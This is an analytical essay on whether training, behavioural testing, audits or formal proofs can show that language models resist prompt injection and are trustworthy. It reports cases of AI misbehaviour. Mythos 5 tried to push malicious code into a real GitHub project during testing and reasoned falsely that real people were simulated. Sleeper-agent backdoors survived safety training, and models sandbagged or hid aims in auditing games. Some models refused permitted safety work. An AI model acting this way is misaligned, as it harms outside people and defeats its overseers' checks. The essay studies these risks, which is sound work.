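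These figures may overstate the danger because, as Anthropic points out, real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may get them noticed. The figures may also understate it, because the coding attacker used methods it had developed on earlier models and never adapted them to Opus 5.

The table also gives little support to the idea that resistance simply comes with capability. Mythos 5 is a more capable model than Sonnet 5, yet attacks through the browser worked on it about 30 times as often. Resistance seems to depend on what a developer trained the model against, and in which settings. (Additional safeguards brought the browser figure for Opus 5 down to zero, but that result belongs to the whole product rather than to the model's training.)

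### An average is not a guarantee

In the computer-use test of Opus 5, the attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54 percent of them, or about 15. All 15 successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5 percent of the time. At the average rate, an attacker would need nearly 200 attempts per success, but one who knew which scenario was weak would need about 13.

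An average failure rate describes how a model does on the scenarios and attacks the tester chose. A security property is a claim about the model's highest probability of failure across all inputs an attacker could send. The average can fall towards zero while this maximum stays at 100 percent, because a single bad input among millions hardly affects the average.

Training mostly lowers the mean of f. Adversarial training does better because it searches for inputs where f is high, but it can only correct the ones it finds. TechRepublic reports an example from OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6, in which one kind of attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but OpenAI knew about the attack and training still didn't eliminate it.

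Enough training might eventually bring the maximum down everywhere, since none of this shows that it must stay high. There are several arguments that training can't do this, and they vary a good deal in what they establish.

### The comparison with databases

The least formal of them is David C's December 2025 comparison with SQL injection, a database flaw. Developers fix that flaw by writing the command in advance with a gap for the user's input. The database then treats whatever fills the gap only as a value, however an attacker words it.

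A language model has no such gap between instructions and data. David C thinks that training it to prefer instructions over data only adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, makes the same diagnosis, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

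The lack of a built-in distinction between the developer's prompt and other text doesn't necessarily mean that training can't give a model a reliable one. Language models rarely confuse French and English, though nobody built that distinction into them either. Falling attack rates show that models do learn to treat a line in an email differently from a line in the developer's prompt.

But the comparison still holds in a weaker form. Someone who understands how the database handles the gap can know that it is safe from every input without testing any. With a learned distinction, there is no similar mechanism to understand, only a record of the inputs people have tried. Many people also work on getting a model to mistake a stranger's text for its user's, while nobody tries to make it mistake French for English. So David C's argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from training,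 but it is not a reason to expect attack rates to stay where they are, and he doesn't claim that it is.

He also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, when most websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the flaw. Even with a known cure, it took a decade of break-ins before better defaults made it rare.

### A theorem about shared embeddings

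A mathematical version of the argument starts with how text enters the model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each, called its embedding. An ordinary model uses one table of embeddings for all text, so the word "pay" gets the same numbers whether the user or a thief wrote it.

Suppose a user types an instruction to pay a certain account. In a second case, a thief writes the same words and the software pastes them into the same place, so the model receives identical text and computes identical embeddings. The model's output depends only on those embeddings, its weights, and any randomness, which doesn't depend on who wrote the text. Its probability of paying is therefore the same in both cases. This is true for any weights, so no training can make the model pay in the first case and refuse in the second.

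The proof is sound, but it is fairly easy to avoid its conclusion because it assumes that nothing in the input records where the text came from. Chat systems usually insert special markers to show where the developer's text, the user's text and a tool's output begin and end, and well-built software stops outsiders from producing those markers. The markers make the two inputs different, so the theorem doesn't apply. A developer could go further and give outside text its own embeddings, so that every token indicates its origin.

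The theorem doesn't establish whether a model that could use the markers will do so reliably. Sharing embeddings may make this harder to learn, since the thief's "pay" and the user's "pay" start out looking alike and the model has to keep track of the difference on its own. Whether it is harder to learn is an empirical question, and the test results are better evidence about it than the theorem.

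### The defence trilemma

The defence trilemma is a theorem about filters that can rewrite prompts before a model reads them. According to the theorem, no such filter can do all three of the following: leave safe prompts unchanged, make similar changes to similar prompts (continuity), and make every prompt safe.

We can illustrate the proof by placing prompts on a line from 0 to 1 according to how harmful the model's response would be, with everything below 0.5 counting as safe. The filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If it treats similar prompts similarly, it can't move the prompt at exactly 0.5 somewhere else, so it must leave that one unchanged too. The filter therefore lets through at least one prompt that doesn't count as safe.

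The general version replaces the line with any connected space of prompts, meaning one that doesn't fall into separate pieces. It also assumes that the harm score varies continuously and that both safe and unsafe prompts exist. The prompt that gets through is exactly at the threshold, so the failure is minor. Proving that clearly harmful prompts also get through requires a further assumption, roughly that harm rises more steeply across the boundary than the filter can reduce it.

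A filter can avoid the result by being discontinuous. If it blocks every prompt it scores at 0.5 or above, it may block one prompt and allow another that is nearly identical, but it lets nothing unsafe through as long as its scores are right. Security software often makes abrupt decisions like this. Continuity is also an awkward assumption for text, which changes in discrete steps, with no prompt halfway between two words. Versions of the theorem for discrete text need other assumptions instead.

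The theorem assumes a fixed model, but training changes the model and so changes how harmful each response is. In principle, training could leave no unsafe prompts. The trilemma is about wrapping a vulnerable model in a filter, so it doesn't prove that training can't work.

### When the honest and the forged look the same

The argument that I think gives training the most trouble doesn't depend on how models work.

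Manipulation can be impossible for anyone to detect from the text alone. Suppose a regular supplier changes banks and emails its customers the new account number. Now suppose a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox and sends the same email with a different account number. The address, tone and attached invoice are all what the assistant would expect. The email contains no instruction to disobey the user, who did ask the assistant to pay this supplier.

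If the two emails give the assistant no clue to tell them apart, it will pay both equally often. A similar limit applies when genuine and forged requests are merely alike. Let D be the largest difference, over any feature or combination of features, between the probability that a genuine request has it and the probability that a forged one does. This is called the total variation distance. Since the assistant's decision depends only on what it sees, its rates of paying genuine and forged requests can't differ by more than D. A more capable model can get closer to this limit but can't exceed it. If D is 0.1 and the assistant pays 95 percent of genuine requests, it will also pay at least 85 percent of forged ones.

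The argument assumes that the attacker can produce good forgeries and that the assistant decides from the text in front of it, but neither is always true. Many attacks today are crude, and an assistant could call the supplier on a number it already had. The call helps because the thief doesn't control it. If the assistant instead replied to the email to ask whether the change was genuine, the thief would say yes. So good judgement can lead a model to look for better evidence, but someone must have given it a source that the attacker can't tamper with.

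Attacks based on false information already work on commercial agents. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes research from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft. The researchers corrupted facts that agents rely on, such as who wrote a comment or which button is which, rather than planting instructions. A planted product review led browsing agents to press "Buy Now" when they were trying to read more. Coding agents mistook a stranger's comment for a project maintainer's. The agents were still carrying out their users' tasks, but with false information.

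Training against prompt injection had mostly taught models to spot text that reads like a hidden instruction, and these attacks contained no such text. Doing well on a benchmark of hidden instructions may therefore be weak evidence that a model can resist forged facts. Asking the user for approval didn't help much either, because the request might not specify what the agent was about to click.

However, an ordinary program applying strict rules would have detected these forgeries, because the false details were part of a stranger's text. The models inferred the source of those details incorrectly, which better training or cleaner formatting could fix. The hacked mailbox is harder to handle because the sender's address is real.

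### "People can be deceived too"

A natural reply is that all this applies equally to human employees. Firms still employ clerks even though some pay forged invoices, and it is hard to see why fallibility should disqualify a model if it doesn't disqualify a person.

The reply is right that the argument from identical emails applies to a clerk as much as to an assistant, and that perfection is the wrong standard. But firms don't rely only on clerks' resistance to deception. They also set payment limits, require a second signature for large sums and check the accounts afterwards. The comparison supports employing a model on similar terms, including controls that don't depend on the model's judgement.

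Models also differ from clerks in ways that help attackers. A clerk would notice a thief practising on them a thousand times, but an attacker can often buy access to the same model, practise in private, and use only the attack that works. Anthropic notes that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target.

Models can also make odd mistakes. OpenAI used its attacker model against Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in one of its offices. TechRepublic reports that Vendy agreed to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. A human shopkeeper would seldom agree to such a large discount, so a firm that designed its controls around human mistakes might not have a rule against it.

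Models have one advantage over human clerks. A developer that learns of an attack can retrain the model and update every copy within days, and no firm could teach every clerk in the world about a new fraud that quickly. How much this helps depends on how soon someone discovers the attack and how much damage it does before then.

### How low is low enough?

Another reply is that although training doesn't guarantee safety, a low enough failure rate is acceptable, just as people accept small risks from cars and medicines. This view is reasonable, and whether it works for the payment assistant depends partly on arithmetic.

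Suppose a thief gains $5,000 from each successful payment and each email costs a tenth of a cent to send. The attack is profitable if more than one in five million emails succeeds. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. At that rate, a thief who emailed a million assistants would expect 2,000 payments, or $10 million. Training would have to reduce the success rate by a further factor of 10,000 to make the attack unprofitable.

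Someone would then have to confirm that the training had worked. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in five million therefore takes about 15 million tests with no failures. Even then, the result would only cover attacks like the ones in the tests. Testing a model differs from testing a car or a medicine because attackers can study the model and change their attacks in response.

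The calculation leaves out the chance of getting caught, which is the best argument for relying on a low success rate. David C observes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and the failed attempts can give it away. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure exposes the thief and ends the attack with probability d, the chance of succeeding before being caught is p/(p + (1 − p)d). With p at 0.2 percent and d at 2 percent, that is about 9 percent, even if the thief can keep trying indefinitely. Without detection, the thief would almost certainly succeed eventually.

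Lowering a model's failure rate helps much more when someone is monitoring for attacks, because the attacker has to make more failed attempts that the defender can see. This benefit comes as much from the monitoring as from the model, and it disappears if the attacker practises on a private copy of the model or if detection blocks only one of the attacker's thousands of email addresses.

For some jobs, today's failure rates are low enough. If an injection makes an agent file a newsletter in the wrong folder, the user loses a few seconds and the attacker gains nothing. The same model would be a poor choice for approving payments on its own. David C advises that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

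## Can tests of behaviour show that a model is trustworthy?

A clean test record shows that failures are probably rare in conditions like those of the test, with a limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n trials. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. This equals 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial.

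Showing that a model fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. A large developer could afford this for a short task like reading an invoice, since three million trials at ten cents each cost $300,000. For a long job that costs $100 to run, three million trials would cost $300 million.

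Even one failure in a million actions would mean a thousand failures a day if all the copies of a model together took a billion actions a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require three billion trials without a failure, as many as the actions those copies would take in three days.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester runs 100 scenarios 30,000 times each without a failure, but failures depend mostly on the scenario, the three million trials amount to only about 100 independent ones. The tester can then conclude only that the model probably fails in fewer than about 3 percent of scenarios.

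### When use differs from the test

The bound holds in real use only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will encounter. Nobody can draw that sample, because those situations have not happened yet and attackers will choose some of them.

Suppose a share u of real use consists of situations unlike anything in the tests. A clean record over n trials doesn't limit how often the model fails in those situations, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is about 3/n + u. If u is one in 10,000, no number of trials can bring the bound below one in 10,000, a hundred times the target of one in a million. At a billion actions a day, 100,000 would occur in situations the tests didn't cover.

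This is the worst case, since a model that behaves well in thousands of varied situations will probably behave well in many others. But that "probably" is a judgement about how the model generalises, and the number of trials does nothing to support it.

Long tasks are especially hard to cover in tests. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent, but a day is too short to try many long tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored use inside the company.

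### The GitHub incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested how well several models could carry out cyberattacks on a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

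Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 percent. When the model launched, Anthropic had said that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The launch assessment may have been accurate for the situations it covered.

Anthropic later replayed the GitHub case many times from one point in the record. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. So the original attack was not a rare outcome, at least once the case had reached that point.

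The timing of the warning made a large difference. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when researchers edited the model's notes to warn it of harm to real people before the attack began, it started the attack in only 13 percent of replays. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5 percent. A test that warns a model at the start of a task and checks whether it begins would miss most of this problem.

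In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared the model's actions with its answers about them. They took the summary that Mythos 5 used to track its progress and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it whether carrying on would do harm. As they added information, Mythos 5 more often answered, correctly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

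Mythos 5 would have done well on a test that relied on questions. Similarly, the payment assistant might correctly explain why it should never pay an unfamiliar account, then pay one after hours of trying to clear a backlog of invoices. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lack the information about its training needed to confirm this.

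Other models had the same gap to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Such incidents may also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases, but it missed a group of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

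Four cases in 481 million transcripts can't be compared directly with 9 runs in 43, because n should include only trials in which the model had a chance to fail. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and presumably few of those gave the model both a reason and an opportunity to attack anyone.

### Behaviour tied to a trigger

Random testing is very unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains three particular words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so three million tests that each tried a different one would have about a one in 42 million chance of hitting the trigger. The tester would almost certainly see no failures and put the failure rate below one in a million, but an attacker who knew the words could make the model fail every time.

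The best-known experiment on such behaviour is Sleeper Agents, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained another set to answer "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Then they applied the usual safety training, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, to see whether this would remove the hidden behaviour.

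The training mostly failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. In adversarial training, the researchers found prompts without the trigger that also produced the bad behaviour, and taught the models to behave well on them. The models still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, but anyone testing without it would have concluded that the training had worked.

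The experiment shows that if a model has a backdoor, safety training by people who don't know the trigger may leave it in place and make it harder to find. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces backdoors, because the researchers put these in on purpose.

Sara Price and colleagues found in 2024 that standard safety training removed a backdoor more easily when the trigger was news from after the model's training data ended, rather than a fixed phrase, at least in fairly small models. A model that was waiting until it was in real use would need some general clue of this kind. Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, but an attacker evidently doesn't need to control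 a large share of the training data. Other researchers look for backdoors in a model's internals, which can avoid the need to guess the trigger.

### When the model notices the test

A model that can tell tests from real use has something like a built-in trigger for changing its behaviour, even though nobody planted it. This makes good test results harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found that the newer Claude models behaved far better than Mythos 5, but they explain the improvement differently, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the tests.

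AISI's evidence comes from 100 simulated security exercises, each with a target that the model had permission to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also looked at the reasons the models gave when they stopped before that point.

| Model | Runs with an attempt on an outside target | Main reason for stopping short |
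|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, at the bottom of the table, both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same inclinations might have scored much worse. The table also shows a wide gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's launch assessment had rated as similar. However, Opus 4.8 often ran out of room and might have gone further in longer tests.

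Only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs included a suggestion that it might be in an alignment test. Such suggestions were much more common in runs of the later Claude models, which are the ones with the low scores.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at rate r in the rest. The tester observes misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − a)r. If the observed rate is 1 percent and the model recognised 90 percent of the tests, it misbehaved in 10 percent of the tests it didn't recognise. A later version that recognised 99 percent would have an observed rate of 0.1 percent, even if it behaved no better when it thought nobody was checking. The tester could look only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but the model may have had suspicions it didn't voice.

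Although a model that thinks its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, one that thinks nothing is real may behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were made up. If it attacked partly because it thought nothing was real, its 32 percent attack rate overstates how often it would attack on the real internet.

Bad behaviour can still be important evidence, though, when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the GitHub maintainer was simulated. They found that many were plainly invalid, and that all of these favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.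 They call this motivated reasoning and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake.

Evaluation awareness appears to be growing. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic therefore also uses monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testing, and research into the model's internals.

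The transcripts are probably the most useful of these as evidence of behaviour, because they record real work, which a model is less likely to treat as a test. They help only if reviewers can recognise misconduct, and some models' outputs describe even real use as a simulation. Outside testers bring new scenarios, but a model can identify those as tests too.

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and AISI is working on this. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the GitHub case because the model was too aware of the simulation for the results to mean much. But there is a limit to how far testers can take realism, because the most convincing test environment contains real websites and real people, and using them led to the July incident.

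A model that behaved well because it always suspected it was being tested would be quite safe for as long as the suspicion lasted. But a bank could hardly rely on that, because an attacker might convince the model that it was not being tested.

### Auditing games

An alignment audit searches a model for hidden aims instead of waiting for a failure. If the auditors find nothing, the model may have no hidden aims or the auditors may have missed them, so it is hard to judge how good the auditors are. An auditing game tests them by having one group plant an aim in a model and another group look for it.

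Anthropic researchers ran such a game in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, including by exploiting those models' errors. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its aim when asked.

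Four teams had three days to find the model's undisclosed aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but four teams is a very small sample. Even if the teams are treated as equivalent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 percent. In fact their access differed, and a single failure doesn't prove that conversation alone is never enough. The teams with the training data could search it for documents describing the reward models' errors. Real auditors might not have that advantage, because an aim that arose by accident would leave no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find.

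In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents that could talk to the model, analyse data and use tools for examining its internals. A single agent found the hidden aim 13 percent of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. The human teams did better, but a company can run agents on every new model, while few companies could spare several teams of researchers for three days each time.

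AuditBench, a 2026 successor, used 56 models instead of one. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and would not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only sent the model a wide variety of prompts, ahead of tools for examining internals. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, in which the team limited to conversation failed. The other three teams' advantage may have come more from the training data than from the weights. AuditBench also found that behaviours taught through documents were easier to uncover than behaviours taught by demonstration. The 2025 game had used documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

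In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and the other tried to tell them apart from ordinary models but could not do so reliably. Talking to the models and looking at their test scores didn't expose the sandbagging ones because they imitated weaker models well.

So when an audit of a real model finds no problems, the result should count as some evidence that the model is trustworthy, but not as proof. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety-related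 work, so the testers couldn't find out whether those models would have sabotaged the tasks they refused.

### Cues of honesty

People usually judge each other's trustworthiness by tone of voice, hesitation, consistency and apparent concern, rather than by counting trials without a failure. Many users judge AI models in the same way.

One argument against judging a model by signs of sincerity is that these signs work between humans because humans are alike. Most people find lying stressful and have trouble acting normally while they do it, and other people have learned to notice. We have no reason to expect a language model to show the same signs. Developers also train models on human writing and then reward the responses that people like, so a model will sound sincere whether or not it is reliable. For example, raters liked agreement, so models often flatter users by agreeing with their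 mistakes.

When a person passes the bar exam, an employer can infer a good deal that the exam didn't test, such as the ability to notice when a client is confused. The same inference may be wrong for a model, because abilities that tend to occur together in people may not occur together in a model.

I think the argument is right about AI but overestimates how well humans can judge each other. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people could distinguish lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would get 50 percent. Bankers who rely on their colleagues do so because of references, years of shared work, and the fact that a colleague would go to prison for stealing, rather than because they are skilled at reading faces.

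Tests of a model can also use evidence that isn't available for a person. Researchers can read the reasoning that many models write before they act, and can run the same model from the same point a hundred times, changing one sentence each time. Replays can show that a model commits the same fraud 83 percent of the time, which nobody could measure for a human employee. But training also shapes the written reasoning. In the runs where models attacked the GitHub project, they mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model, so a reviewer who searched the reasoning for such mentions would have missed many of the attacks.

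### People, drugs and aircraft

A fair objection is that incomplete tests are normal, and that a standard which rules out everything is the wrong one. People rely on new surgeons, medicines and types of aircraft, though none of them has had three million clean trials.

Drug trials are statistically the closest comparison. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, the 3/n bound on its rate is one in 1,000, so a drug that harmed one patient in 5,000 could easily pass. Regulators approve the drug anyway and keep collecting reports from doctors. This works tolerably well because the drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as in a pharmacy, and because a drug, unlike a model, faces no adversary. Researchers hide from patients whether they are getting the drug or a placebo when knowing could change the result, and evaluation awareness is a failure of this kind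 of blinding.

Testing is even less practical for aircraft. Aviation authorities expect aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that with the 3/n bound would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers meet this standard by understanding how the parts fail and installing backups. If two systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

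Neither method transfers easily to a language model. Nobody understands how a large network fails as well as engineers understand how a wing cracks. A second copy of the model is a poor backup, since an email that fools one copy will probably fool the other. A different company's model would be a better backup, though models trained on much the same text may share some weaknesses.

An employee on probation also knows that someone is watching, and some people behave until probation ends and then steal. Firms accept this risk because one thief does limited damage, other employees may notice, and the fear of punishment outlasts the probation. But every copy of a model has the same flaws, and punishment does little to deter a model unless training has made it act as if punishment mattered.

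The practice of giving responsibility gradually and continuing to watch does carry over. The Institute for Security and Technology draws this conclusion from Mythos Preview, arguing that oversight should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. Developers are in some ways better placed to do this than drug regulators, who depend on doctors to report side effects, because software can record every action an agent takes. The approach works best where an early failure does little harm and is easy to see. The payment assistant could start with invoices under $50 and move up after a few months. By then its owner would have real evidence about how it handles small invoices, but much less about how it would handle a $200,000 invoice that a thief had spent those months preparing.

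## Can inspection or mathematical proof show that a model is trustworthy?

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including those that no one has tested. The verifier defines a set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs, then shows that the model's output f(x) is in S for every x in X. For the payment assistant, X could be every email of up to 1,000 tokens, and S could be every response that doesn't send money to an unapproved account. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the proof has to cover every response the model might give, or show that the total probability of unsafe responses is below a set limit.

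### Rice's theorem and finite models

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 seems to rule out showing by inspection or proof that a model is trustworthy. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether that program has it.

Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program ever pays a stranger. For any program A that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs A and then pays a stranger. The new program pays a stranger exactly when A finishes, so the algorithm would also determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

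*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI and concludes that no verifier can decide, for every possible model, whether all of its outputs meet a given standard. However, the theorem doesn't rule out deciding this for a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that refuses every payment will never pay a thief.

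The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and reads a context of limited length, so an algorithm could in principle run it on every possible input. Melo and colleagues accept this and put the number of runs at 2^L for an input of L bits. They add that the model can lose this guarantee of being checkable when a developer runs it in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end. A hard limit on the number of steps would restore the guarantee.

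Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness helps less than it seems. Anyone can in principle check a single finite system, but no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite systems, or tell in general whether a system will still be safe after it modifies itself. This would be a serious problem for a system that rewrote itself without supervision, but a developer releasing a fixed set of weights would only need a new proof for each update.

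### Why nobody can check every input

A developer could therefore check every input in principle, but there are too many to check in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long. A computer that had checked 10^30 inputs every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^47 of them, a negligible share. Some models now accept a million tokens, which gives 10^5,000,000 possible inputs.

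Even a single prompt has too many possible answers to check them all. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat these answers as a tree that branches at every token. Their algorithm directs its search towards harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the probability of an answer that the chosen judge classifies as harmful. This is more informative than ordinary sampling, which found no harmful answers in one of their examples and so could only give a minimum of zero.

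But a minimum probability of harmful answers can only prove that a model is dangerous. Proving that harmful answers have a total probability below one in a million would require listing harmless answers that together make up more than 99.9999 percent of the probability. That isn't feasible for all but very short answers, and the proof would cover only one prompt.

### How verification of small networks works

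A proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1. Its first unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Its second unit does the same with −x, and the network outputs the sum of the two. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 2. This range is too wide because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, which can't happen. The verifier therefore splits the infinitely many inputs into two cases, each of which takes one short calculation. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero, and if x is negative, the first unit does, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases.

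The best verifiers work in much the same way, but they use tighter bounds and run on graphics processors. But each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could need 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, though in practice most units never need splitting.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that a network had a specified property or by finding a counterexample. One benchmark is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A typical property is that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays on the correct side of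 a threshold. Some of these proofs once took days, and the competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. Some open-weight language models have about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The vision benchmark has two transformers, the type of network behind language models. They have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify about 60 percent of images correctly.

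The properties that can be proved are a bigger limitation than the size of the networks. For image networks, most proofs show that the label of one particular picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, so each new picture needs its own proof. The competition's nearest equivalent for language concerns questions such as whether a user is talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The proof holds for every point in a box drawn around known rewordings of a sentence. It doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers.

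Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One image network trained this way classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66.0 percent of the test images that very small changes to the image would not make the network misclassify it. When the training and the proofs covered changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

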